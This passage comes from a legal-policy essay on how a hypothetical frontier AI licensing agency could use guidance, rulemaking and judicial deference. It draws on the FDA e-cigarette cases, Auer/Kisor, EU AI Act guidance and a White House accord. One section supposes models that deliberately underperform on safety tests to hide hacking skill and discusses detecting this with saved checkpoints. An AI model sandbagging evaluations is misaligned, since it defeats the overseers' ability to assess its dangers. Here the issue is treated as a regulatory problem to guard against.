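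### What the FDA told e-cigarette companies

The federal tobacco statute of 2009 is a close model for AI licensing. Nobody may sell a new tobacco product until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finds that selling it would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". The Supreme Court explained in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC* (2025) that the agency must weigh the risks and benefits for the whole population, including how likely the product is to make smokers quit and non-smokers start. The statute lets applicants rely on "well-controlled investigations" or on other "valid scientific evidence" that the FDA considers sufficient.

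In 2016 the FDA brought e-cigarettes under this statute, which made most products already on the market illegal to sell without authorization. The agency delayed enforcement to give companies time to apply, and a court eventually set an application deadline of September 9, 2020.

Before the deadline, FDA officials described what they wanted in public meetings, guidance documents and a proposed rule. They said that applicants did not have to submit any specific type of study, and that long-term studies were unnecessary because the products were so new. Companies could instead use reviews of published research, although the FDA called these "a less robust form of support" and wanted the evidence tied to each company's own product. Companies could choose which products to compare with their own, as long as they justified the choice. The FDA said it would focus enforcement on flavored cartridges,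 which teenagers preferred. It also said that marketing plans, which explained how companies would keep products away from minors, were "critical".

More than 500 companies applied, covering over 6.5 million products. In July 2021 an internal FDA memorandum said an application had a "fatal flaw" if it contained neither a randomized controlled trial nor a longitudinal cohort study, which follows the same people over time. A second memorandum in August said the agency would also consider other robust evidence, but the FDA withdrew it eight days later. The agency began issuing denials the next day and refused 320 applicants and about 1.2 million products in the first wave. It did not finish the rule on what applications must contain until October.

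Two of the companies the FDA refused, Triton and Vapetasia, made liquids for refillable e-cigarettes in flavors such as "Killer Kustard Blueberry". Both had submitted a review of published research that found too little evidence to tell whether flavors help people stop smoking. Vapetasia added a survey in which 83% of respondents said e-cigarettes had helped them quit. The FDA replied that the survey was not adequately tied to Vapetasia's flavored products. Neither company had a trial, a cohort study or other robust evidence that its flavors helped adult smokers more than tobacco-flavored products would. The FDA did not evaluate the companies' marketing plans, "for the sake of efficiency".

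### The change-in-position test

In *Wages and White Lion Investments v. Food & Drug Administration* (2024), the full Fifth Circuit appeals court ruled for the companies. The majority accused the FDA of a "surprise switcheroo", as the National Law Review recounts, because the agency had told companies one thing in its guidance and then refused their products for failing to do another.

On April 2, 2025, the Supreme Court unanimously vacated that ruling. Justice Samuel Alito analyzed the dispute under the two-step change-in-position doctrine. A court first decides whether the agency changed an existing policy, for instance by acting inconsistently with its earlier statements. If so, the court decides whether the agency showed that it knew it was changing course and gave good reasons for the new policy. The agency must also consider any serious reliance on the old policy, but it need not prove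 that the new one is better.

Alito found that the FDA had made few commitments it could break. He read the agency's statement that no specific studies were required to mean, in context, that many kinds of study might be good enough. The FDA had not explicitly told companies to compare their flavors with tobacco flavor, but it had recommended comparisons between products and had repeatedly raised concerns that sweet flavors attracted young people. Alito therefore called the requirement "a natural consequence" of the guidance. The companies had tried to make such comparisons in their applications, which suggested that they had understood the requirement.

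Alito treated the focus on cartridges the same way. The FDA had never promised to leave other devices alone, and even if it had changed its mind, evidence that teenagers had moved from flavored cartridges to flavored disposable products gave it a good reason. Nor had the companies seriously relied on the earlier enforcement priorities, because their applications were among the first the FDA decided. He contrasted them with an industry that had relied on an agency's policy for decades.

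The companies suspected that the FDA had secretly applied the "fatal flaw" memorandum. The agency denied using it, and the Supreme Court accepted the denial because the companies had not made the strong showing of bad faith that courts require before questioning such a statement.

The decision gives agencies a reason to hedge their guidance. Alito described the FDA as "unable or unwilling to say in clear and specific terms" what applicants had to provide, yet the FDA won largely because of the caveats in its guidance. Justice Sonia Sotomayor joined the opinion but disagreed with that description. She thought the FDA had reasonably left companies some flexibility, and that they should have expected to need rigorous evidence given the risk to young people. If courts penalized hedging, agencies might also issue less guidance, since the companies did not claim that the tobacco statute required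 the FDA to issue any. Still, if the frontier AI agency says a test "may be sufficient", developers should allow for the possibility that the agency will later find it insufficient.

### The marketing plans

The FDA no longer disputed that it had changed its position on marketing plans. It argued that the error was harmless, because it had later read essentially identical plans from other companies and still refused their products. The Fifth Circuit had rejected this argument, holding that an agency's error is harmless only if the law would have required the same result anyway.

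The Supreme Court called that too strict. A court also need not send a case back if the mistake clearly had no bearing on the agency's procedure or its decision. But Alito doubted the FDA's argument too. *Chenery I* requires courts to judge a decision on the agency's own grounds, and the FDA could cite no case in which the Court had excused a legal error because a later decision showed that the agency would have reached the same result. The Regulatory Review's *Recent E-Cigarette Decision Leaves Unanswered Questions* (2025) observes that he left the question to the Fifth Circuit with little further guidance.

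The frontier AI agency could easily make the same mistake. Suppose it calls deployment plans critical, ignores Applicant A's plan to verify users' identities, and later rejects an identical plan from another developer. Its lawyers would want to cite the later decision to defend the earlier one. A court could not reject that argument just because the agency had discretion to decide either way, but the agency might still lose.

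### The questions about rulemaking

Triton and Vapetasia also suggested that the FDA should have set its requirements by notice and comment. They could have based this on the APA or on the tobacco statute, which requires notice and comment for "tobacco product standards". The Supreme Court did not decide whether either law required rulemaking, because it had not agreed to hear that question and the parties had barely briefed it. Alito also assumed, without deciding, that the change-in-position doctrine applies when an agency departs from nonbinding guidance.

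In 2026 the Fifth Circuit answered both rulemaking questions in cases brought by other companies. In June, a panel held in *VDX Distro v. FDA* (2026), reproduced by Law.co, that the required comparison with tobacco flavor was not a product standard. Product standards set fixed limits on a product's attributes, such as a ban on strawberry cigarettes, whereas the comparison was a method of applying the public health test. The tobacco statute's own rulemaking requirement therefore did not apply.

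On August 19, another panel held that the APA did require notice and comment. Keller and Heckman, the law firm that represented the winning companies, says in *Fifth Circuit Vacates FDA PMTA Denials, Reinforces APA Limits on Informal Adjudication* that the judges looked at the standard's practical effect. FDA staff had to refuse any application that lacked the comparison, whatever else it contained, and the requirement covered an unlimited class of future applicants. The agency had developed it internally instead of drawing it from the facts of a particular application. The panel cited the FDA's internal memoranda as evidence, although the Supreme Court had declined to find that the agency secretly enforced the "fatal flaw" policy.

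The ruling canceled the denials in seven consolidated cases but did not authorize the companies to sell anything. The FDA can reconsider the standard or adopt it by rule. Keller and Heckman describe the litigation as still active, and the Supreme Court may disagree with the panel. Alito wrote in *Wages* that forcing the FDA to state its comparison standard in advance would be in tension with *Chenery II*.

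For now, a developer that cannot show a change of position has another argument. It would be weak against the orders on A, B and C, because the agency drew each criterion from what it found in that developer's model. It would be stronger if the agency had instructed staff in an internal memorandum to refuse every model that lacked a particular test. The developer might also be able to sue in the Fifth Circuit. VDX could do so because a Texas retailer joined its case, and a frontier AI statute with a similar review provision might let a developer do the same with a Texas customer.

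### A new test after the training run

Suppose Developer D spends $500 million (again an invented figure) training a model and submits good results from the agency's standard exercise. The agency has begun to worry that some models deliberately do badly on safety tests. It asks D to repeat the exercise on copies saved at different stages of training, to see whether the model's hacking skill rose and then suddenly disappeared. D kept only the final copy and would have to repeat the whole training run to produce the earlier ones, so the agency refuses the license.

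In one version of the story, the agency had never mentioned saved copies. In the other, it had published this statement before D began training:

> Results from the finished model are sufficient. Applicants do not need to keep copies from earlier in training.

D therefore deleted its earlier copies so that nobody could steal them. The factors from *Retail, Wholesale* come out differently:

| Factor | The agency had said nothing | The agency had made the promise |
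|---|---|---|
| First case to raise the issue | Favors the agency | Favors the agency |
| Gap or abrupt departure | The test fills a gap, which favors the agency | The test reverses a clear position, which favors D |
| Reliance | D relied only on silence, which favors the agency | D deleted its copies because of the promise, which favors D |
| Burden | $500 million, which favors D | $500 million, which favors D |
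| Purpose of the statute | Favors the agency if hidden skills would make the exercise worthless | Favors the agency for the same reason |

The denial after silence is more likely to stand. D cannot invoke the change-in-position doctrine, because the agency had no position to change, and *Chenery II* lets an agency address a new problem in the first case that raises it. The agency must still explain why tests on the finished model don't resolve its concern. A court could be troubled by the size of the burden, so the agency would be wise to accept other strong evidence, such as the results of briefly retraining the finished model to see whether a hidden skill returns. D would have little basis for objecting if it still had the copies and could test them in three weeks.

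The agency might say that neither denial is retroactive, because each only prevents a future release. In *De Niz Robles*, the immigration board also denied that its decision was retroactive. Gorsuch answered that the board had attached new consequences to a choice that De Niz Robles could no longer undo. D made that kind of choice when it deleted its copies, and in the second version the agency had told D that deleting them was safe.

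The agency can abandon a bad test despite its promise. It could refuse D's license if it acknowledged the promise, explained what it had since learned (for example, that two licensed models had turned out to have hidden skills), and seriously addressed D's reliance. If it merely called D's evidence "insufficient" without acknowledging the promise, a court should set the denial aside. Even a well-explained denial might fail the balancing test, since *Bell Aerospace* also left open cases of heavy reliance on an agency's earlier position.

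If D won in court, the agency would have to reconsider the application, but it could still refuse a license if it had evidence that this particular model was hiding dangerous skills. Without such evidence, it could license D's model with closer monitoring and require saved copies only for training runs that begin after the announcement.

D's position also depends on the wording and form of the promise. If the agency had written that results from the finished model "will generally be sufficient", D's position would be much closer to what it would have been if the agency had said nothing. The Supreme Court only assumed that the doctrine covers nonbinding guidance, so a developer about to spend $500 million would be safer with a commitment in a rule, or in an order addressed to that developer.

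## Stating criteria in guidance documents

Agencies often make promises like the one to Developer D in guidance because they can publish and change it without inviting comments. According to the Washington Examiner's *Backdoor rulemaking*, federal agencies had identified more than 73,000 guidance documents by September 2020, and the number grew by about 46% in two years under President Biden. The article draws on research by the Pacific Legal Foundation, a libertarian legal group.

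A new frontier AI agency could publish guidance on material uplift within weeks of opening. The law limits what the agency can require through guidance, but applicants will probably do what it asks anyway.

### What the APA exempts

The APA exempts interpretive rules and policy statements from notice and comment but does not define them. Courts often use definitions that the Justice Department published in 1947. Under these definitions, an agency issues an interpretive rule when it tells the public how it reads a statute or one of its own rules, and a policy statement when it tells the public how it plans to use its discretion. The frontier AI agency would be issuing an interpretive rule if it announced that "critical infrastructure" in its statute includes water systems, and a policy statement if it announced that staff will look closely at any model with a gap of 20 points.

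For an interpretive rule, courts ask whether the agency could have reached its position by interpreting the existing text. In *Hoctor v. U.S. Department of Agriculture* (1996), a dealer in big cats had a six-foot fence around his property. A federal rule required structurally sound enclosures, and department officials had decided in an internal memorandum that this meant a fence at least eight feet high for dangerous animals. The Seventh Circuit held that the department needed notice and comment to set the eight-foot minimum. The words "structurally sound" give no reason to choose eight feet over seven or nine, even though eight may be a sensible height for a tiger's fence.

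The 20-point line has the same weakness. The agency can't derive 20 rather than 18 from the statute's words "adequate safeguards", so it would have to defend the number as a policy statement. Courts then ask whether the agency has left itself free to decide a particular case differently. The FDA failed this test in *Community Nutrition Institute v. Young* (1987). It had announced that it would treat corn as adulterated if the corn contained more than 20 parts per billion of aflatoxin, a poison made by mold. The D.C. Circuit held that the number needed notice and comment because the FDA had used mandatory language and had required producers who exceeded the limit to get exceptions.

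### Guidance that went too far

*Appalachian Power*, the usual example of an agency pushing guidance too far, also involved permits. Under a 1990 statute, factories and power plants need operating permits, which states issue and the EPA can block. A 1992 EPA rule required states to add regular emissions monitoring to a permit if the underlying pollution standard had none. In 1998 two EPA officials signed a 19-page guidance document that said states also had to check whether the monitoring in most existing standards was good enough and add more if it wasn't.

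In *Appalachian Power Company v. Environmental Protection Agency*, power companies and trade associations challenged an EPA guidance document. The EPA replied that the document was not binding and pointed to its last paragraph, which described the policies as "intended solely as guidance". Judge Randolph (2000) rejected this argument. He noted that the EPA had put the same paragraph at the end of all its guidance since 1991, and that the rest of the document read "like a ukase", a czar's decree. He wrote that guidance is binding in practice if an agency treats it like a legislative rule, bases enforcement on it, or leads people to believe that permits will be invalid unless they comply with it. While the companies were negotiating permits, state officials were citing the guidance to demand continuous smoke monitors where the existing standards relied on trained observers.

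The D.C. Circuit set aside the whole document. Judge Randolph found that the EPA had in effect amended its 1992 rule, which let states add monitoring where it was missing but not question whether existing monitoring was adequate. The change could be expensive, since the companies said a single smokestack test could cost tens of thousands of dollars.

The same court has since become less willing to give weight to practical pressure. In *National Mining Association v. McCarthy* (2014), coal companies challenged EPA guidance recommending stricter conditions in water pollution permits. Then-Judge Brett Kavanaugh called the law on this subject "quite difficult and confused". He gave the most weight to a document's actual legal effect, but also considered how the agency described it and whether officials had since applied it as binding. He accepted that applicants might feel pressure to follow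 the EPA's recommendations, but states and applicants could legally ignore them. The companies therefore could not challenge the guidance until a regulator refused a permit because of it.

### Two versions of the material uplift guidance

The frontier AI agency could probably defend this version:

> Staff will generally treat a gap of 20 percentage points in the standard exercise as a sign of material uplift. An applicant may submit results from another test, or explain why a gap this large does not show material uplift for its model. Staff will consider that evidence before making a recommendation. The agency will refuse a license only if the evidence about the applicant's model shows that its safeguards are inadequate under the statute.

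A court would likely set this one aside:

> Applicants must submit results from the standard exercise. A gap of 20 percentage points or more counts as material uplift. Reviewers shall refuse any application that reports such a gap unless the developer has added the safeguards listed in the appendix. This document is guidance only and creates no enforceable rights.

In the second version, the agency leaves its reviewers no discretion and requires a specific test that the statute does not mention. The disclaimer at the end contradicts the rest of the document. A developer could probably challenge the document before applying for a license.

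The first version is safer but less useful to the agency. Unlike the agencies in *Storer* and *Texaco*, which had valid rules, an agency that relies on a policy statement must justify the policy in every case as if it had never issued the statement. If Applicant A's lawyers challenge the 20-point figure, the agency must answer them, and it must answer again if Applicant B raises the same challenge.

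An agency can word its guidance flexibly and still apply it rigidly. Suppose it publishes the first version and then refuses each of the next 30 applicants whose model shows a gap of 20 points, whatever else they submit. Most courts would still focus on the document's text. *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind*, a 2019 study by Yale law professor Nicholas Parrillo, found only one appellate decision that clearly struck down guidance for rigid practice alone. It came from the Fifth Circuit, which also relied on practical effect when it set aside the FDA's e-cigarette denials in August 2026.

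Promising to grant licenses can also expose the agency to a legal challenge. If it wrote that it "will license" any model with a gap below 20 points, the water utilities could object that it had bound itself without hearing from them. Judge Tatel (2011) accepted a similar complaint from an environmental group about EPA guidance, which said that regions still failing an old ozone standard could use alternatives to the pollution fees Congress had prescribed. The D.C. Circuit set the guidance aside, partly because EPA staff could no longer reject a region's plan on the ground that it used an alternative.

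### Changing an interpretation

An agency that has interpreted its own rule can change that interpretation without notice and comment, though this was in doubt until the Supreme Court decided *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015). According to Midpage's *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Assn*, the Labor Department wrote in 1999 and 2001 that mortgage-loan officers did not fall within an exemption from overtime pay, decided in 2006 that they did, and withdrew that view in 2010. The mortgage bankers argued that the 2010 change needed notice and comment. They relied on *Paralyzed Veterans* (1997), in which the D.C. Circuit had required the procedure whenever an agency significantly revised a settled interpretation of its own rule.

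All nine justices ruled for the department. Justice Sonia Sotomayor reasoned that an agency must change a rule by the same procedure it used to make the rule, and that the APA does not require notice and comment to make an interpretive rule. Courts cannot add procedures that Congress left out, but they can still reject a new interpretation as arbitrary.

*Appalachian Power* relied partly on *Paralyzed Veterans*, and that part of its reasoning is no longer valid. Its central point still holds, because the EPA went beyond reinterpreting the 1992 rule and asked for something the rule did not cover.

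The difference would matter if the agency had adopted the 20-point test as a rule. The rule would leave open whether the comparison teams, the "teams without it," can use other AI products, and the agency could say in guidance that they may use anything on the market. If developers later began selling powerful hacking models to a few vetted customers, the agency could narrow its reading to products that anyone can buy, and under *Perez* it could do so without notice and comment. But if it announced that the comparison teams could use no AI at all, a developer would argue that "without it" means without the model under review, and that the agency was rewriting the rule. A court would not have to accept the agency's reading in either case.

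### Why applicants follow guidance that doesn't bind them

Parrillo's study for the federal body ACUS is the best evidence on what guidance does outside court. He interviewed 135 people between September 2016 and July 2017, usually for 60 to 90 minutes. About 26% worked for agencies, 48% for industry and 19% for advocacy groups or unions. Of the 100 people outside government, 58 were former agency officials. The interviews covered eight areas of regulation and focused most on the EPA and the FDA.

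He found that companies often face overwhelming pressure to follow guidance, but that the pressure varies a great deal and officials seldom create it on purpose. Much of it comes from statutes that make companies get approval before they act. Parrillo identified four things that make the pressure worse in such schemes:

- how much the applicant needs the approval;
- how uncertain it is what the agency will accept;
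- how much it costs to apply again after a refusal;
- how freely the agency can delay.

Drug approval has all four. A former senior FDA official told Parrillo that applicants had two rules: find out what the FDA wants, then "do it and don't argue." Another former official said that when a company asks to run a different study from the one in the guidance, the FDA will often allow it but warn that the method will be "a review issue." The company then learns whether the study is acceptable only after paying for it.

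The prospect of delay can be enough to make companies do what an agency asks, even without a threat of refusal. A former senior EPA official said that carmakers do whatever the agency's vehicle office asks because they need its certificate before they can ship a new model. A company could sue over a delay of about five years, but a rival can get ahead in only one or two years. The same official said that paper mills push back much harder. They must renew their air permits every five years, but if a mill applies on time, its old permit stays valid until the agency decides.

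Before the EPA registers a pesticide, the maker follows the agency's guidance on what studies to run. Afterwards, the EPA can cancel the registration only through a long proceeding, and an EPA official said that makers can then answer its requests with "thanks, we're not interested".

Companies that deal with an agency constantly also follow guidance because they will break some rule sooner or later and want officials to trust them when that happens. Parrillo found less pressure to follow guidance where these relationships were weak and companies needed no approval, as in most workplace-safety regulation.

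We can't infer from the study how often agencies insist on their guidance. Parrillo found his interviewees by asking well-connected people for names, and then asking those people for more, so the percentages describe his sample, not regulated companies in general. The method suits his purpose of finding out how the pressure works. It also helps that advocates at Public Citizen, a group that monitors the FDA, agreed with interviewees who had opposing interests that the agency has the most leverage before approval.

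Frontier AI licensing would rate high on all four factors. A developer that has spent $500 million on a model can't earn anything from it without a license, and the term "material uplift" is vague. If the agency rejects the developer's own test, running the standard exercise takes more months, during which competitors may release better models. The developer will also need a license for its next model. Even under the first version of the guidance, few developers would risk submitting a 22-point gap with an argument that it was acceptable.

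Congress could reduce the pressure more effectively than the agency could by rewriting its guidance. It could set a deadline for decisions, or keep an existing license in force during renewal, as it did for the paper mills. Extending existing licenses would not help a new model, which has none.

### The FDA's good guidance practices

The FDA has the most developed safeguards. Congress wrote some of them into a 1997 statute, and the agency added details in a 2000 regulation. For guidance that contains a new interpretation or deals with complex or controversial science, the FDA normally publishes a draft, takes comments and then issues a final version. It can skip the draft if asking for comments first isn't feasible. For minor changes, it publishes the guidance at once and takes comments afterwards.

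The FDA's regulation on guidance documents bars the agency from using words such as "must" and "required" in them except to describe an existing legal duty. Each document states that readers can use another approach if it satisfies the statute and regulations. FDA staff, however, can depart from guidance only with a good reason and a supervisor's agreement. Applicants therefore get some consistency from reviewers but are not bound by the guidance.

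Publishing guidance in draft would help the frontier AI agency, because outsiders could point out flaws in the exercise before staff started using the 20-point figure. But drafts don't much reduce the pressure on applicants to follow the guidance. A trade association official told Parrillo that companies seeking approval almost always follow FDA drafts before they are final, since a draft is the best evidence of what the agency currently thinks. The stated right to use another method also does little to reduce the pressure if the agency tells applicants who ask about a method only that it will be a review issue. Talking to applicants early helps more, and FDA staff do meet companies before they apply, although they mostly explain the published guidance.

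Parrillo recommends what he calls principled flexibility. When an agency lets one applicant depart from guidance, it should publish its reasons and treat later applicants in the same position the same way. This protects the agency from accusations of favoritism, which are a large part of why officials refuse exceptions. A company that spends heavily to follow the guidance will complain if its competitor doesn't have to follow it. Evaluating each request and writing the explanation takes staff time, but with perhaps ten applications a year, the frontier AI agency could manage this more easily than the FDA can.

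Professor Yackee notes in a report for Business of Government, a research center, that agencies have no uniform process for issuing guidance and no common way of involving the public.

### Presidential orders and Justice Department policy

In 2007, the White House budget office asked other agencies to adopt practices similar to the FDA's for significant guidance. President Trump went further with two executive orders on October 9, 2019. Executive Order 13891 required agencies to put their guidance in a searchable online database and generally to take comments on significant documents for at least 30 days. Executive Order 13892 barred agencies from treating a departure from a standard that appeared only in guidance as a violation of law.

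President Biden revoked both 2019 orders on January 20, 2021. President Trump revoked Biden's order four years later but did not expressly restore the earlier ones. On January 31, 2025, he ordered agencies to identify ten existing regulations for repeal whenever they proposed a new one, and he defined "regulation" to include guidance. That order has an exemption for national security functions, which a frontier AI agency might be able to invoke.

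The Justice Department has also changed its policy on guidance repeatedly. In November 2017, Attorney General Jeff Sessions barred the department from using its own guidance to coerce people outside the government. Under a memorandum issued two months later, its lawyers could not use other agencies' guidance to create binding requirements in civil enforcement cases. Attorney General Merrick Garland withdrew both policies in July 2021. Attorney General Pam Bondi rescinded Garland's memorandum on February 5, 2025, and reinstated the 2017 prohibition.

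These policies would do little for Applicant A. They mainly govern the Justice Department's own conduct, whereas A faces a licensing agency that can deny its application. An administration can also withdraw them whenever it wants. If Congress wants applicants to have a dependable right to comment on guidance or propose another test, it should put that right in the licensing statute, as it did for some of the FDA's practices.

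Congress can also cancel some guidance directly. CRE's *Reining In Government by Dear Colleague Letter* describes a White House budget office memorandum confirming that guidance can count as a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act. In 2018 Congress used the Act to cancel a five-year-old bulletin on discrimination in car loans.

### Europe's guidelines and code of practice

The European Union already has guidance for the most capable AI models, backed by binding law. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, and developers of the most powerful ones to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, but it does not require a license. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

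In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on who has the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. It generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> computing operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. A company that modifies someone else's model usually takes on the duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The guidelines don't bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but they constrain the Commission somewhat. The Court held in 2005 that when the Commission publishes guidelines on how it will use its discretion, it cannot depart from them in a particular case without giving reasons consistent with equal treatment.

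The code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission approved, describes how to meet the duties. Developers choose whether to sign. Those who sign can use the code to demonstrate compliance, and those who don't must show the Commission that they comply by other adequate means. The Commission can also take a signer's commitments into account when it sets a fine. The FDA similarly says that companies may use methods other than those in its guidance, and in both cases those that do should expect more questions. Meta refused to sign the code in July 2025 and could still release models, which a license applicant could not do after a similar refusal.

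In substance, the code is closer to an open-ended standard than to the 20-point test. Developers of the most powerful models must consider whether a model could help people carry out cyberattacks, but they set the acceptable levels of risk themselves and explain their choice to the Commission.

### The White House accord

The closest American counterpart, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI), is not backed by any such law. Leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it on September 29, 2026. According to *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026), a developer should have internal controls that track dangerous capabilities and block cyberattacks, a dedicated team to run those controls, an outside auditor to check them, and an independent board committee to oversee the work. The vice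 president used the occasion to praise cooperation with AI companies over regulation, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

The accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies agreed to form the teams and hire auditors by the end of the year. They also committed to have "minimum internal standards for internal controls" by January 31, 2027, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Their boards' committees will aim to meet by then. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

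| | EU guidelines | EU code of practice | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | European Commission | Independent experts, with Commission approval | The administration and six companies |
| Legal duty behind it | AI Act | AI Act | None |
| If a developer does not follow it | The developer can dispute the Commission's reading in court | The developer must show compliance another way | No legal penalty under the accord |

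The accord isn't guidance in the APA's sense either, because agencies issue guidance to explain how they read a law or will use a power, and the accord consists of promises by companies. A court would therefore have no reason to ask whether it is a disguised rule. A company that publicly claimed to have hired an auditor when it hadn't might face a deception case from the Federal Trade Commission, but for the false claim rather than for breaking the accord.

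Companies may still feel they have to comply, given what happened to Anthropic's models in June. Outsiders can at least see what the government is asking for in the accord, because Trump posted the text online. But the framework for testing models before release was still secret on September 9, when a coalition including the AI policy group ARI (2026) asked him to publish it.

Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering giving the accord legal force. A licensing agency could not do that just by writing in guidance that every applicant "must" have an outside auditor. Unless the licensing statute already required one, the agency would need to make a rule or explain in each order why that developer's safeguards were inadequate without an audit.

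## Court deference to an agency's reading of its own rules

An agency that wants to avoid a fight over the 20-point threshold can take only the open-ended criterion through notice and comment ("Uplift is material if it substantially exceeds what public sources offer an attacker") and decide afterwards what the words mean. Commenters will find little to attack in such a vague criterion. Once the agency adopts it, the criterion has the force of law, and under *Perez* the agency can interpret it, and later change the interpretation, without asking for comments again.

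An agency can avoid writing a precise rule by issuing a vague one and interpreting it later, but this works only if courts accept its interpretations. If judges must accept any reasonable interpretation, the agency gets nearly the effect of a precise rule without exposing the precise version to criticism. But the agency will have to defend its interpretation later, and may lose, if judges interpret the rule for themselves.

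### Seminole Rock and Auer

In *Bowles v. Seminole Rock & Sand Co.* (1945), a case about wartime price controls on crushed stone, the Supreme Court said that when a regulation's meaning is in doubt, the agency's interpretation controls unless it is "plainly erroneous or inconsistent with the regulation", a phrase courts repeated for decades.

The doctrine is usually named after *Auer v. Robbins* (1997). Police officers in St. Louis sought overtime pay, which a Labor Department rule denied to salaried employees. Officers did not count as salaried if their pay was "subject to" reduction for poor work, and the police manual listed pay cuts among the possible punishments. Four appeals courts had held that such a manual was enough to show that officers were not salaried, while two others required evidence that a department actually cut pay. The Labor Secretary supported the second view in a brief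 to the Supreme Court. The Court accepted that reading, and the officers lost.

Justice Antonin Scalia wrote the *Auer* opinion but later turned against it because he came to think that deference encourages an agency to write vague rules so that it can decide later cases however it pleases (Hammond and Walker 2025, *Stare Decisis and the Missing Administrability Inquiry*). There is little evidence for this. Hammond and Walker cite a study by Daniel Walters of federal rules issued between 1982 and 2016, which found no measurable increase in vagueness in response to *Auer*. Agencies also have reasons to be clear, since companies comply more readily with a rule they understand and the next administration can easily reinterpret a vague one. But Walters studied agencies in general, and an agency that must publish a criterion before it knows how to measure the danger has a stronger reason than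 most to word it loosely.

### Kisor v. Wilkie

James Kisor, a Vietnam veteran, applied for disability benefits for post-traumatic stress disorder in 1982. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) refused because its psychiatrist found that he didn't have the disorder. Kisor reopened the claim in 2006 with a new diagnosis, and the VA granted benefits from 2006 but not from 1982. A VA rule allowed earlier payments if the agency found "relevant" service records that it had not considered the first time. Kisor had two, both confirming that he had fought in Operation Harvest Moon. The VA's appeals board decided they weren't relevant because nobody had disputed that he fought there. The Federal Circuit thought both sides' readings of "relevant" were reasonable, so it accepted the board's.

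In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), all nine Supreme Court justices agreed to set that ruling aside, but they voted five to four not to overrule *Auer*. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that Congress would generally want the agency to resolve ambiguities in its own rules, because the agency usually knows what it meant, is better placed than a court to make policy judgments the text leaves open, and can give one answer for the whole country. Only three justices joined that part of her opinion. Chief Justice John Roberts supplied the fifth vote out of respect for precedent and agreed with her limits on the doctrine.

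Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for some or all of the other four justices depending on the point, would have ended this deference. He objected that judges must accept the agency's view "even when that interpretation doesn't represent the best and fairest reading" (quoted in Reason's *A new Supreme Court case tests the limits of judicial deference*, 2026). He also argued that deference lets agencies avoid notice and comment. Kagan replied that an agency must always base enforcement on the underlying rule, which did go through notice and comment, and that courts keep the final word on what the rule can mean.

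When the case went back, the Federal Circuit decided that "relevant" had only one reasonable meaning in the rule after all, the VA's, and ruled against Kisor again, this time without deferring to the agency.

### The conditions for deference

Under *Kisor*, a court should defer only if all of these are true:

1. The rule is genuinely ambiguous. The judge must first work through its text, structure, history and purpose, and may not give up because the rule is hard to read.
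2. The agency's reading is reasonable, meaning that it falls within the range those tools leave open. Kagan added that this is "a requirement an agency can fail."
3. The reading is the agency's official position.
4. It draws on the agency's expertise.
5. It reflects "fair and considered judgment". A position the agency adopted to win a lawsuit doesn't qualify, and neither does a new reading that unfairly surprises the people it affects.

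Suppose a model helps attackers far more than anything they can find free online, but only slightly more than a rival product that anyone can subscribe to for $200 a month. The agency reads "public sources" to mean free ones, so it finds the uplift material and requires the developer to add safeguards. The developer answers that the rival product is public because anyone can subscribe, just as a restaurant is open to the public even though it charges for meals.

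A judge would start with the rest of the rule and the explanation the agency published with it. If the agency gave "websites, textbooks and commercial software" as examples of public sources, the developer wins, however the agency announced its reading. If the agency said nothing useful, the rule's purpose supports both readings. An attacker with $200 gains little from the new model. But if each model becomes part of the baseline for the next, a series of small improvements could produce a very dangerous model without ever counting as material uplift. A judge could fairly call the rule ambiguous and the agency's reading reasonable, though a reading that excluded free websites would not be.

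The remaining conditions depend more on how the agency states its view:

| Condition | Staff email to the developer | Published guidance | Reasoned license order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine ambiguity | Depends on the rule | Depends on the rule | Depends on the rule |
| Reasonable reading | Probably met | Probably met | Probably met |
| Official position | Not met | Met if the agency's leaders adopt it as the agency's view | Met if the commissioners issue it |
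| Relevant expertise | Doubtful without technical analysis | Met if it explains how attackers use free and paid tools | Met if it relies on test results |
| Fair and considered judgment | Unlikely to be met | Met if published before developers relied on another reading | Good on reasoning, but the applicant may be surprised |

A court would not defer to the email because one employee cannot commit the agency. Kagan cited lower courts that had refused to defer to a mid-level official's speech and to a memorandum about a telephone call. But an agency's head does not have to approve every interpretation personally. The Supreme Court once deferred to official staff memoranda that the agency had published in the *Federal Register*.

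To keep a court from treating guidance as a disguised rule, the agency will want to write that the document contains only staff views and that applicants may disagree. But the more firmly it says so, the less the document looks like an official position that a court would defer to. Kagan cited an appeals court that declined to defer to regulatory guides because the agency had said they were not authoritative. To address both concerns, the commissioners could formally adopt the reading of "public sources" as the agency's interpretation of its rule, while staff describe the 20-point figure as a rule of thumb.

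An order states the agency's official position if the commissioners issue it and treat it as precedent, but it may not if a single hearing officer decides the case. In *Kisor*, the government's lawyer suggested that the Board of Veterans' Appeals' decision might not qualify, because about 100 board members each decide cases alone and their roughly 80,000 decisions a year set no precedent.

An agency's expertise can help it interpret even an ordinary word like "public". In Kagan's example of airport security, everyone knows what a liquid is, but deciding whether a jar of pâté counts requires knowing why liquids are dangerous on a plane. The licensing agency could similarly explain that free and paid tools reach different attackers, perhaps because sellers can identify and cut off paying customers. That explanation would draw more on the agency's expertise than an argument from the dictionary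 alone.

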